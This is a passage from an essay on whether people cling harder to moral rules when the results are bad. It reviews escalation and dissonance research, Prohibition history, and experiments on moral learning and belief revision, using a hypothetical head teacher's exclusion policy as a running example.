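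Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers found even less evidence of escalation in a Polish replication of Staw's study (Economics and Business Review, 2021). Their 365 participants put more money into whichever project was succeeding, no matter who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, they didn't ask people to justify that choice in writing, which might have made them more attached to it. In earlier attempts they list, escalation appeared in a simulation of managers' decisions but not in one about marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. Dhanda and colleagues also tried to repeat a different study, about a bet on when a bus would arrive, and found that being responsible for the bet didn't make their 568 participants more willing to continue it.

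In a 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of research, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues treated escalation as robust, with many causes, including personal responsibility. As with the essay experiments, though, the larger recent replications should count for more on Staw's central claim. So far they give little reason to think that bad news makes people invest more.

Responsibility may instead affect how people interpret the results. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found in two experiments that people who had started a failing course of action were biased towards reinvesting when they evaluated information about it, and that this partly explained why they put in more. If this is right, the head's main problem is how she judges the evidence before she decides how much to spend. After the same presentation on the 40 fights, she would see a stronger case for carrying on than her successor would.

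Putting more into something that has disappointed can also make sense. Suppose the school has spent £90,000 on a supervised room for excluded pupils and needs another £10,000 to finish it. If the finished room would bring benefits worth £15,000, the school should finish it, even though the whole project will have lost £85,000. It would be a mistake to spend the last £10,000 for a benefit of £5,000 because so much money has already gone. Spending more also doesn't show that someone has become surer of the policy, since a head who asks for the extra money may be worried that the policy can't work without it.

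### The price of changing one's mind in public

Other people may also make it harder to change course. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, asked Americans to judge the chief executive of a company that had completed 90 per cent of a new product when a competitor launched a better one. In one version the executive paid to finish the inferior product, and in the other he abandoned it. People thought the executive who carried on had more integrity and was more benevolent, but they saw much less difference in competence.

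In a second experiment, 602 people could send part of a small bonus to someone they believed had faced the same decision. The researchers would triple the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it. People sent 60 per cent of their bonus to someone who had carried on, compared with 47 per cent to someone who had stopped. This difference in trust was somewhat justified. When real participants made the decision, those who carried on were willing to return 35 per cent of the money, and those who stopped 31 per cent.

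These decisions were about business, but moral positions may be harder to abandon. Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, compared reactions to leaders who had changed their minds after first giving either a moral or a practical reason for their view. Across 15 studies with more than 5,500 participants, people considered the leaders who had given a moral reason more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. Even participants who agreed with the new view reacted this way, and they hardly ever saw the change as courageous. Kreps and her colleagues argue that this happens because people treat a moral position as a promise to keep it.

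If so, the head's retreat to principle makes it harder for her to back down later. Had she told parents, "We think this will reduce fighting", she could have announced after two years that it hadn't. Once she has told them that justice demands exclusion, the same announcement would make her sound as if she never meant it. She therefore has a reason to stand firm in public whether or not she feels any dissonance. This differs from impression management as an explanation of laboratory results, because she could lose her job and the parents' support.

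It is less clear that people persist in order to gain this trust. Dorison and colleagues told some participants that their partner would see whether they carried on, and told others that their decision would stay private. Among 1,589 people, this made no detectable difference to whether they carried on. The researchers suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them. But the preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports an unpredicted result, that people persisted more at a task when they thought a partner could see their decision.

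### Four disappointing years

Suppose the head's confidence that exclusion is worth keeping starts at 80 out of 100, and that a bad year would lower it by 10 points if she took the figures at face value. After the first bad year, it does fall to 70. But each year she also draws a conclusion that makes her discount the next year's figures.

| Disappointing year | Points lost | Confidence afterwards | Her conclusion |
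|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 70 | The staff are careless |
| Second | 5 | 65 | No log can measure discipline |
| Third | 2.5 | 62.5 | Exclusion was always about justice |
| Fourth | 0 | 62.5 | The figures are beside the point |

If she had taken all four years at face value, she would have ended at 40. The numbers are invented, but they show how she can get stuck without ever becoming more confident.

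Her first conclusion may be sensible, as long as she finds out whether the staff have improved. The second does more damage because it makes every later count less convincing to her, including one by an outside inspector. After the third, no figure can change her mind about keeping the policy.

She has also been acting on these conclusions. After the second year, she gets the governors to pay for the supervised room, so the policy now has a budget and a member of staff whose job depends on it. After the third, she writes to parents about justice. By the fourth year, a governor who wants to end exclusion has to persuade her to give up the room, find the member of staff another job and explain the letter. These commitments make the policy harder to end, even though they aren't evidence that it works.

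A good year would show whether she means what she says. If fights fall to 25 in the fifth year and she puts the figure in the school newsletter, she has been discounting only the bad results.

The experiments on these steps each lasted minutes and used different people and different topics. Nobody seems to have followed one person through the whole sequence, so the sequence remains a plausible guess about how the steps fit together.

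### American Prohibition

Prohibition in the United States lasted long enough for its supporters to see and respond to its results. The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Many of its supporters thought the liquor trade wrong in itself, but they also expected great benefits from ending it. On the eve of the ban, the evangelist Billy Sunday held a mock funeral for drink in Norfolk, Virginia. He promised that slums would soon be a memory and that the country would turn its prisons into factories.

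Americans did drink less under Prohibition. Since nobody recorded illegal sales, the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from deaths, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals. They concluded that it first fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent over the next several years. The historian Jack Blocker (2006), in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, points out that problems with drink had started to decline before 1920, when many states already had their own bans, so the national ban can't explain all of the fall.

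The forecasts about crime and prisons failed badly. Gangs grew rich on illegal alcohol, and the federal prisons became overcrowded instead of emptying. The recorded murder rate rose from about 7 per 100,000 people in 1920 to nearly 10 in 1933, though some of that rise may come from changes in which states reported their deaths, and murder had other causes.

In March 1929, after nine years of disappointing results from Prohibition, Congress passed the Jones Act. It raised the maximum penalty for a first offender who made or sold alcohol from six months in prison and a $1,000 fine to five years and $10,000, although it asked judges to distinguish casual offenders from commercial ones. This looks like a clear case of doubling down, but the law's supporters had several possible motives.

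Dissonance fits the behavior of some leading campaigners. Wayne Wheeler, the chief strategist of the Anti-Saloon League, had spent his working life on the cause. The government required manufacturers to poison industrial alcohol so that people wouldn't drink it, but some drank it anyway and died. Wheeler called each of them "a deliberate suicide", blaming the drinker rather than the policy. But he may have believed from the start that drinkers were responsible for their own deaths. He also died in 1927, before the Jones Act passed, so his motives can't explain it directly. By the late 1920s many defenders of the ban had fallen back on principle, arguing that citizens must obey the Constitution, which would be true however much people drank.

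For members of Congress, party interest is a better explanation. The Anti-Saloon League had built its power by moving its voters from one candidate to another over Prohibition alone, so a politician could lose his seat by voting against it, but he didn't have to give up drinking. George Cassiday, who supplied alcohol to Congress for ten years, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 1930 that about four in five members drank. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, complained that politicians would vote for stricter enforcement and be drinking cocktails half an hour later. Daniel Okrent's *Last Call* (2010) also describes how Congress failed to redistribute seats after the 1920 census, which kept power in rural areas where support for the ban was strongest. A congressman who drank and voted for the Jones Act may have felt dissonance about his hypocrisy, but he may have had no belief in Prohibition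 to protect.

The League also had a stake in its own survival, because it had donors, salaried staff and a purpose that would disappear with repeal. After Wheeler's death, one faction of its leaders wanted stronger enforcement and another, led by Ernest Cherrington, wanted to persuade people not to drink. Either programme would have kept the League going, so the need to survive doesn't explain why the harsher one won.

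Many supporters may simply have believed, with good evidence, that the government had never enforced the law properly. The federal government had at most a few thousand agents for the whole country. Maryland never passed an enforcement law of its own, and New York repealed its law in 1923. Mabel Walker Willebrandt, the federal official in charge of prosecutions, reached much the same conclusion even though she had not campaigned for Prohibition before she took the job. When she left in 1929, she published a book that blamed Prohibition's problems on political interference and incompetent agents, and argued for better enforcement.

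But the campaigners had helped to cause the weak enforcement they complained about. Wheeler had estimated that enforcement would cost only about $5 million a year, and the League accepted a system that let politicians give agents' jobs to their friends. By 1929 supporters had long used the excuse that "the law has never had a fair trial." They could have made this claim testable by saying how far drinking or crime should fall under the new penalties, and by when. Even then, the results would have been hard to interpret, because the Depression began within months and people with less money buy less alcohol. In 1931 a commission appointed by President Herbert Hoover reported that enforcement was still inadequate but opposed repeal, although several of its members separately called for repeal or major changes.

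Some committed supporters changed sides. Sabin had welcomed Prohibition for the sake of her two sons, but in 1929 she founded a women's organisation to campaign for repeal. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a lifelong teetotaller whose family had given $350,000 to the Anti-Saloon League, announced his change of mind in a public letter in June 1932. He wrote that he had come "slowly and reluctantly" to believe that drinking had increased, that illegal bars had more than replaced the old saloons, and that respect for the law had collapsed. These results changed his forecast of what Prohibition would do, but not his moral belief that people were better off without alcohol. He later paid for a study of how states should control its sale.

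Rockefeller was probably wrong if he meant that Americans drank more than before the ban. He may have been thinking of the rise in drinking since the early 1920s, or of the wealthy people he knew. Or perhaps, once he had decided that the ban did more harm than good, he found it easy to believe that it had done no good at all, since people who give up a policy can distort the facts as much as those who keep it.

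His change of mind was also safer in 1932 than in 1925. The Depression had made the loss of taxes and jobs from the liquor trade look much more costly, and repeal was becoming popular. Other wealthy opponents of Prohibition had financial interests in repeal. Pierre du Pont, the industrialist, hoped that taxes on alcohol would let the government cut income taxes. A public change of mind is no better evidence of someone's private reasons than a public refusal to change.

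Prohibition ended in December 1933. Repeal required a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by 36 of the 48 states, so 13 states could have kept Prohibition in force after most Americans had turned against it. The ban's long survival is therefore weak evidence of how firmly anyone believed in it. To find out whether a particular supporter became more convinced as the results got worse, a historian would need evidence such as that person's private letters from both the early and the late 1920s.

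## Do people rely less on moral rules when they see bad results?

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people don't generally respond to a rule's bad results by sticking to rules more firmly. In its four experiments, with 2,328 participants, people started to change how they made moral decisions after seeing the results of about a dozen choices. John D. Rockefeller Jr., by contrast, watched Prohibition for twelve years before he publicly changed his mind.

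### Thirteen dilemmas

Each participant read 13 dilemmas based on historical events, in which a moral rule favoured one choice and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. In one, set in 1987, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. If the participant pushes him off, he will probably die, but the people below can climb out. Otherwise, many of them will probably drown. Other dilemmas were about buying stolen financial records to convict tax evaders, legalising physician-assisted suicide, and quitting a job at a laboratory that experiments on animals.

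After each choice, participants read what happened, which depended on their randomly assigned group. In the rules-fail group, following the rule always turned out badly and breaking it for the greater good always turned out well. If a participant left the man on the ladder, he stayed there and everyone below drowned with him. If she pushed him, he died and the rest escaped.

In the rules-work group, the outcomes were reversed. If she left the man alone, he soon stumbled and fell off, and the others escaped. If she pushed him, his foot caught on the ladder and brought it down with him, and they all died. Participants saw only the outcome of the option they had chosen.

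The table shows the results of the first experiment, which had 387 participants, nearly all of them British.

| Chose the cost–benefit option | First dilemma | Last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rules-fail group (195 people) | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Rules-work group (192 people) | 55.7% | 44.3% |

In the rules-fail group, 32 more people chose the cost–benefit option in the last dilemma than in the first, while in the rules-work group, 22 fewer did. The pattern was the same in the other three experiments.

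The rules-fail group chose the rule option less often as they saw more failures, the opposite of what we would expect if people generally doubled down. Nearly a third of them still chose it in the last dilemma, though, and we can't tell from an average whether a few had become stricter. One participant wrote that the outcomes were so unpredictable that it seemed better to concentrate on the initial moral decision.

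Results from the rules-work group show that learning from results can also make people stricter. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people who insist on following rules whatever the consequences may do so because breaking rules went badly for them. The head teacher may have become strict after giving boys second chances at her previous school and regretting it. If so, her evidence includes what happened there as well as the 40 fights.

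### Learning about a strategy

A participant who pushes the man and sees everyone else escape could learn that pushing people off ladders can save lives, though that lesson will rarely apply. She could also learn that acting is better than standing by, or that weighing good and bad consequences works better than following rules. Only the last lesson is about a strategy, or way of making decisions. Maier and colleagues call learning of this kind metacognitive learning.

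They designed the dilemmas to distinguish learning about strategies from learning whether to act. In eight dilemmas, acting meant breaking a rule (for example, pushing the man), and in the other five it meant following one (for example, quitting the animal laboratory). A person in the rules-fail group who had learned only that acting leads to good results would quit. If she had learned that cost–benefit reasoning leads to good results, she would stay, because the laboratory's vaccines could save many more animals than the research harms.

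The researchers' simplest model of learning about a strategy gives each strategy a value, which is how well the person expects it to turn out. After each outcome, the value of the strategy she used changes:

new value = old value + learning rate × (rating of the outcome − old value)

Participants rated each outcome from −100 to +100, and the model divides the rating by 100. Suppose a woman in the rules-fail group starts with a value of 0.2 for both strategies and has a learning rate of 0.3. She leaves the man on the ladder, reads that everyone drowned, and rates the outcome −80. Her value for following rules becomes

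0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.8 − 0.2) = −0.1

Her value for cost–benefit reasoning is still 0.2, which is now 0.3 higher than her value for following moral rules. The model converts this gap into a probability, using a number for how sensitive she is to such gaps. If that number is 2, the chance that she uses cost–benefit reasoning in the next dilemma is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × 0.3)), or 65 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the ferry sank.

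In this model, a bad result makes a strategy more attractive only if the person had expected something worse. A head who had expected 60 fights might trust her rule a little more after seeing only 40.

Another model fitted most people in the rules-fail group better. In it, people count how often each strategy has turned out well or badly. For example, someone who starts as if she had seen rules succeed twice and fail twice, then sees them fail three times, estimates that rules have a 2 in 7 chance of success, or 29 per cent.

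In the three experiments where the researchers compared models, a model in which people learn about a strategy best explained the choices of 85 to 93 per cent of the rules-fail group, but only 28 to 42 per cent of the rules-work group. Most people in the rules-work group seemed to learn whether to act instead. Maier and colleagues think this is because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas there are many moral rules. Learning from the ferry dilemma that she shouldn't kill doesn't teach a person what to do about stolen financial records. People in the rules-work group could also do fairly well by always refusing the proposed action, since refusing turned out well in eight of the 13 dilemmas. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can learn to override rules than that they can learn to trust rules in general.

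### What else changed

After the dilemmas, participants answered questions about whether it is acceptable to harm some people for the greater good. In later experiments, they also rated statements in favour of following moral rules and divided £200 between two real charities. They knew that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. One charity campaigns for trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supports conventional medical research. The third experiment added two more pairs of charities.

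The table shows how far apart the two groups were afterwards, in standard deviations (*d*). Positive numbers mean the rules-fail group leaned more towards cost–benefit reasoning.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting harm for the greater good | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Disagreeing with statements in favour of rules | Not asked | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Donations | Not asked | 0.17 | No clear difference |

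In the second experiment, the rules-fail group gave an average of £97.70 to the charity that campaigns for infecting volunteers, and the rules-work group gave £86.73. This difference only just passed the researchers' planned test. The third experiment, with more than twice as many people, found no clear difference in donations across all participants. People's views about harming some for the greater good changed much more consistently.

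Participants might have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, so in the fourth experiment Maier and colleagues asked the questions about morality and charity in what looked like an unrelated study by a different researcher at a different university. On average, participants started it about two hours after the dilemmas, though 23 per cent started within ten minutes. Those who had shown signs of learning about a strategy still differed in the expected direction in their moral views and donations.

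This makes it unlikely that people were only trying to please the researchers, but the comparison has a weakness. The researchers had planned to test for lasting effects only among people who learned about a strategy, and they identified these learners from their choices in the dilemmas. Someone who had always preferred cost–benefit reasoning would look more like a learner in the rules-fail group than in the rules-work group, and the reverse is true of someone who had always preferred rules. So the learners in the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also fitted models of people who never change, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The figures in the table avoid it because they include everyone.

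People's moral judgements changed less than their choices. Before each decision, participants rated from 0 to 100 how right the proposed action was. In the first experiment, the rules-fail group's ratings of rule-breaking actions rose by about 6 points over the 13 dilemmas. The change in the rules-work group was too small to be sure of, and the second experiment found no clear change in either group. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, they found an overall effect. They suggest that judgements changed less than choices because some people took the question to be about the act itself, whatever its results, and because people worry more about their reputation when they state a moral view. The head might likewise start letting boys off while still saying that every fighter deserves exclusion.

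The second experiment found no sign that people's gut feelings about harmful acts had changed. Participants imagined performing harmless versions of violent acts in a play, such as pointing a fake gun at another actor and pulling the trigger. The two groups felt similarly bad about doing this (*d* = 0.06).

Participants read new dilemmas, for example about attacking an enemy base near civilians, and judged how likely each option was to turn out well. The rules-fail group thought breaking a rule for the greater good was more likely to turn out well than the rules-work group did. Seeing results may have changed people's beliefs about what works and then their moral views, the reverse of the order in Liu and Ditto's essay experiment. But Maier and colleagues point out that people may instead have come to dislike an option and then inferred that it would turn out badly.

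### When the results are less clear

In real life, a moral rule rarely fails every time. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (2025), Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues gave 130 people a similar dilemma 125 times, with results that varied. A runaway wagon is carrying explosives and dangerous pathogens. If it goes left, it may contaminate a reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that kills 2 per cent of those who catch it. If it goes right, onto a closed track, it may kill a colleague working there. Sending it right breaks the company's rules but should lead to fewer deaths. On either track there was also a chance that nobody would be harmed, and it drifted between 25 and 75 per cent during the experiment.

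In 30 per cent of rounds, a computer error sent the wagon the way the participant had not chosen. These errors let the researchers distinguish two ways of learning. Suppose a woman chooses the reservoir, an error sends the wagon down the closed track, and the colleague escapes. If she repeats whatever she did before a good result, she will choose the reservoir again. If she thinks about how the result came about, she will switch to the closed track, because the colleague escaped when the wagon went there.

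When the computer worked, people repeated their choice 90.2 per cent of the time after a good result and 87.0 per cent after a bad one. When it made an error, the figures were almost the same, at 88.6 and 88.7 per cent. In those error cases, people who only repeated what had worked would still have repeated their choice more often after a good result, while people who only reasoned about causes would have repeated it more often after a bad one. The researchers conclude that most people did some of each, with slightly more weight on simple repetition. A head teacher relies on simple repetition when they credit exclusion for a quiet term in which half the pupils who usually fight were off with flu.

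A bad result made people only about 3 percentage points less likely to repeat their choice. One bad result was weak evidence, and repeating a choice was often sensible, so this small drop doesn't show that people were stubborn. The experiment also can't show that people learned about strategies, since they may have learned only which track to choose. But it suggests that people change much more slowly when results are unreliable than when a rule fails every time.

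### Learning from approval and example

People also learn moral rules from those who approve or disapprove of what they do. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (Kusev, Martin and colleagues, 2025), participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as a die with small human figures inside its spots. At first, both groups contained the same number of people, so neither choice saved more lives. Some participants saw the word "correct" whenever they chose the die with fewer spots, and others whenever they chose the one with more. Most learned the rule within 30 rounds and kept following it after the feedback stopped.

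In a second experiment with 240 people, the researchers made one group of hostages larger once the feedback had stopped. People whose rule favoured the smaller group saved the larger one about two-thirds of the time, while people who had never received feedback did so 85 to 89 per cent of the time. Kusev and colleagues emphasise that people readily dropped the rule to save more lives. But in about a third of rounds, people let more hostages die to follow a meaningless rule about spots that they had learned minutes earlier. Those who had learned it best were the most likely to do so. They may have thought the researchers wanted them to keep following it, and people outside the laboratory also sometimes follow rules because others expect them to.

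Calcott and Cushman (2025), in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, found that people adjusted their strategies for moral dilemmas after learning about other people's judgments. The changes persisted, which fits a shift in people's values better than a brief influence from others.

A study of cheating suggests a shallower influence. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) let people lie about a die roll for extra money. Participants lied in 55.3 per cent of rounds on their own and in 69.6 per cent while they were learning to predict the choices of a mostly dishonest group. With a mostly honest group they lied in 60 per cent, which was not clearly different from their rate alone. In the researchers' best model, the dishonest group made cheating more attractive without changing people's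 underlying preferences. The two studies may disagree because a person who lies for a few euros can still think lying is wrong. The cheating study also had only 32 participants.

Maier and colleagues' participants saw the results of their choices with nobody defending the rule. A member of a strict religious or political community may see a rule fail but also see everyone she respects keep to it. None of these experiments tested which would influence her more. Kusev and colleagues cite research by Brady and others on moral outrage online, in which people sometimes learned more from a group's norms than from reactions to their own posts. If that is true of moral rules in general, members of a community could keep following a failing rule even if each of them would have relied on it less after seeing only the results.

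What people learn also depends on which results they notice. In *Selective Attention Can Bias Prosocial Learning From Consequences*, Spiteri, Gao and colleagues (2026) directed people's attention to different effects of their decisions. People who focused on the effects on distant people learned to favour their own group less, while focusing on the effects on people close to them could make them favour it more. The head might think mainly of the pupils who have been safer since she excluded a bully, while a youth worker thinks of the boys who now spend their days in the park. Both could learn from real results of the same policy and still come to disagree more.

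### Would committed people learn too?

Maier and colleagues recruited members of an online survey site without selecting for a strict moral code, and about half of them chose the rule option in the first dilemma. The researchers asked about moral attitudes only after the dilemmas, so they can't say whether people who started with strong convictions learned less. People who scored higher on the questions in favour of rules were no less likely to learn about a strategy, but the dilemmas had already changed those scores, so they don't reliably show what people believed beforehand.

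The researchers estimate that at most 5 per cent of people are strictly deontological, meaning they would keep following moral rules after mostly bad results. They base this on learning models, which best explained the choices of at least 95 per cent of participants. That doesn't show that 95 per cent would give up a rule they care about. The best-fitting model may describe only a small change, and strict rule-followers in the rules-work group saw no bad results from following rules. People can also learn from a story about a ferry when none of their own convictions are at stake.

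The stories left little room for excuses. If a participant in the rules-fail group left the man on the ladder, she read that her decision hadn't saved anyone. Unlike the head, she couldn't blame careless staff or wait another year to see whether things improved. She also couldn't avoid seeing the result.

The participants lost nothing by changing course. They hadn't announced a rule to parents or excluded anyone's child, and nobody they knew would call them hypocrites. The dilemmas also involved several different rules, so a person could weigh consequences more often without giving up any rule they particularly cared about. Even so, weighing consequences more often may feel like a betrayal to someone who sees moral rules as more than rules of thumb.

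Maier and colleagues compare their experiment to learning from stories, such as novels in which a character breaks a rule and regrets it. They argue that real decisions might teach people even more, because participants learned most about strategies when the outcomes seemed realistic. They may be right when results are quick and clear. But they expect people to rely more on other things, such as other people's opinions, when results are late or ambiguous.

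Testing committed people directly would require an experiment about one rule, such as never lying to a patient. Several weeks before the experiment, researchers would measure each person's moral conviction about the rule, how likely she thinks it is to work, and how often she would follow it. They would then randomly assign strongly and weakly committed people to see the rule fail in 80 per cent of cases, see it succeed in 80 per cent, or see no results. Half of the participants would answer in private and half in front of others who share the rule. Researchers could run the same experiment with rules that matter to people on the left, on the right and in different religions.

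If committed people hold harder to a rule when it fails, those who see it fail should become surer of it, and by more than those who see no results. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference (*d* = 0.2), the researchers would need about 390 committed people in each group. They would also need a scale that lets people give a higher answer than their first, since someone who starts at 5 out of 5 can't show that she has become surer. They should ask everyone again a month later, because someone who wavers on the day may later find a reason to keep her rule.

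## What helps a committed person take contrary results into account?

Suppose the head teacher wants to know what the 40 fights mean. Psychologists have tested several ways to make people less defensive about unwelcome evidence, or more consistent in what they believe and do. Depending on the method, she might change her mind about whether exclusion is just or whether it reduces fighting, or she might keep both beliefs and only behave differently. A method that only makes her apply the rule more consistently won't help her learn from the log.

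### Feeling secure before reading the evidence

Steele's self-affirmation theory holds that people mainly want to see themselves as good and capable. If so, someone who has just thought about her other strengths should have less need to defend a belief. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tested this on 72 students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty. Some wrote about a time when a quality they valued, such as their sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves. Others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Everyone then read an invented scientific report against their view. Supporters read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states after those states adopted the death penalty, and opponents read that the rates had fallen.

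The students who had written about a valued quality responded more favourably to the report, scoring higher on a combined measure that included how well they thought the death penalty deterred murder and how reasonable they found the researchers. But their attitude to the death penalty itself moved by 1.74 points on a 13-point scale, hardly more than the other group's 1.56.

In a second experiment, with 80 students, the researchers gave some students a stronger boost by telling them they had scored in the top 5 per cent on a test of reading other people's feelings. They also cut most of the other questions, because they suspected that students in the first experiment had eased the pressure to change by conceding smaller points. This time 26 of the 42 praised students moved at least two points towards the report on a 7-point scale, compared with 15 of the 38 others. That is about nine more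 praised students than would have moved at the other group's rate. Some of them may have felt awkward about rejecting a report from someone who had just praised them, although they sealed their answers in an envelope.

Later experiments on political beliefs were mostly disappointing. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, brought together 11 experiments that eight research teams had run separately between 2008 and 2016, on topics including climate change, the war in Iraq and dislike of the other party. In the largest experiment, about half of nearly 3,800 people did a writing task adapted from the one about valued qualities. They were no less likely than the others to believe conspiracy theories that suited their politics. In theory, affirmation should mainly help people whose views are under threat. Across all the studies, the extra effect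 on those people was about −0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range of −0.12 to 0.08.

None of the teams repeated an earlier study exactly, and five of the 11 experiments did not test how people respond to a report that challenges their views, because they gave people no new information to read. But Lyons and colleagues found much the same when they reanalysed four experiments that had varied the information. They also point out that the earlier studies that found an effect were small, some with about 40 people, and that each found it under different conditions. *Affirmed yet unaware* (Sherman, 2009) reports that affirmation has sometimes made people less open-minded in negotiations or led them to think less carefully about information. The head could spend ten minutes writing about her friendships before she opens the log, but it probably won't help much.

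### Practising what one preaches

Hypocrisy induction makes people aware that they don't always do what they recommend to others. In 1994 Jeff Stone and colleagues had students make a video urging others to use condoms and then recall the times they had not used them. When the students had a chance to buy condoms afterwards, 83 per cent did. In the groups that only made the video, only recalled their lapses or only read information, half or fewer did, though each group had only 18 people.

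*Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation* (Dickerson, 1992) describes a similar experiment with women at a university swimming pool. Those who signed a flyer urging others to save water and then answered questions about their own wasteful habits showered for under four minutes on average, compared with about five minutes for women who had not been approached.

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 38 studies and found that inducing hypocrisy changes both intentions and behaviour. For intentions, the average correlation across 19 studies was 0.35, or a *d* of about 0.75. Those studies averaged only 59 people each, so the true effect may well be smaller, as it was in the essay experiments. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether dissonance was the cause.

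According to Priolo and colleagues, recalling lapses may sometimes be enough without any preaching. However, in *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2024) found a moderate effect in studies that strongly reminded people of the standard, and a weak or undetectable effect in studies that reminded them only weakly.

The students already thought condoms were a good idea, and the swimmers who signed the flyer had just endorsed saving water. The procedure changed their behaviour but not their moral belief. Using it on the head would probably make her stricter, whether or not exclusion works. Her friends in other strict schools might add to the pressure. In five studies with 774 people, the preprint *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* found a larger effect among people who believed more strongly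 that society expected the behaviour.

The procedure might help her learn from the log if she preached a standard about evidence. She could give an assembly on owning up to mistakes and then list the times she had skipped over a bad figure. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### When a clear contradiction makes people defensive

Pointing out an inconsistency can also lead people to defend what they already do. Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni (2022), in *Consistent or inconsistent?*, had 221 people read about the damage carbon emissions cause. Some then reported how often they had failed to do six things that would help, such as eating less meat. They reported more negative feelings than people who had only read the text (2.66 out of 5, compared with 1.93), but they were no more willing to change (both groups averaged 5.39 out of 7). They were also more inclined to say that changing their lifestyle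 was unnecessary, though most still disagreed.

One reason may be that these participants had only read about the standard, not recommended it to anyone. Another may be that the questionnaire gave them 21 or more possible excuses to rate along with the questions about their intentions. Cohen and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their first death penalty experiment. They cite research from 1974 in which unwelcome information influenced a central belief less when people expected to have other ways to respond. If that is right, a governor who wants the head to reconsider shouldn't begin by asking whether the staff, the parents or the building works might be to blame.

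### A case that clashes with a principle

People find it harder to dismiss their own judgement than a statistic. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, used this idea to change a moral belief. Most people agree that in life-or-death situations one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Yet nearly everyone thinks it wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. The researchers expected people who had just judged the surgeon's case to notice the conflict and agree less with the principle.

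In the first experiment, participants judged six short stories, which for some people included the transplant case, and then rated their agreement with the principle on a slider with no numbers. Those who had judged the transplant case agreed with it less (*d* = 0.79). When they rated it again about six hours later, among other statements, the difference was still *d* = 0.59. In a second experiment, some people did not see the principle until the six hours had passed. Among them, a randomly chosen person who had read the transplant case had about a 67 per cent chance of agreeing with the principle less than a randomly chosen person who had not. Nobody had pointed out the contradiction or argued against the principle.

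Only about a third of the participants came back for the second part, 67 of 195 in the first experiment and 120 of 373 in the second. Their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of people who dropped out. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the change is inferred from comparing groups. Some people may have agreed with the principle without imagining that "whatever is necessary" included killing a patient. If so, the case changed how they understood the principle more than what they believed.

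The participants became less attached to a principle of cost–benefit reasoning, but a case might weaken someone's commitment to a strict rule in the same way. Suppose a boy hits back after months of bullying. If the head teacher thinks excluding him would be unjust, she can't also believe that justice requires excluding every pupil who fights. She has to revise the rule or overrule her own judgement of the boy. The philosopher Lerner (2013) describes this as a familiar dilemma in ethics and argues against siding with the principle by default. People often accept generalisations that are false as stated, such as "all ducks lay eggs", though only females do. Similarly, the head may have meant only that pupils who fight usually deserve exclusion.

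She could also deny that the case falls under her rule, by saying that self-defence never counted as fighting. Horne and colleagues think people are especially likely to do this when they hold a conviction strongly and have stated it in public. Whoever chooses the case also has a lot of influence. A governor who wants to end the policy can describe the bullied boy, and a parent who wants to keep it can describe a girl who had to sit beside her attacker the next morning. Neither case is evidence about whether exclusion reduces fighting.

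Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019), in *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, compared appeals to consistency with appeals to evidence. They analysed answers from 405 Americans who had read three arguments against the death penalty, on deterrence, cost and retribution. One group read statistics, for instance that 88 per cent of experts rejected the idea that executions deter murder. The other read arguments that the usual reasons for executions conflict with people's other beliefs. One was that people don't generally think money should decide whether someone lives or dies, so it shouldn't decide here either.

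Agreement with three statements in favour of the death penalty fell by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale among people who read the statistics, and by 0.25 among people who read the arguments about consistency. The statistics had a bigger advantage on questions about deterrence, cost and overall support than on questions about retribution. Miske and colleagues conclude that statistics did not change views based on retribution, probably because people think figures are irrelevant to what a murderer deserves.

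Dilemmas may still work despite this result, because letting someone discover her own inconsistency through a case is different from arguing that she is inconsistent. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so part of each fall might have happened without any reading. Still, it gives the head some reason to start with the log if she wants to know whether exclusion works, and with difficult cases if she wants to know whether it is just.

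### Having to explain a decision

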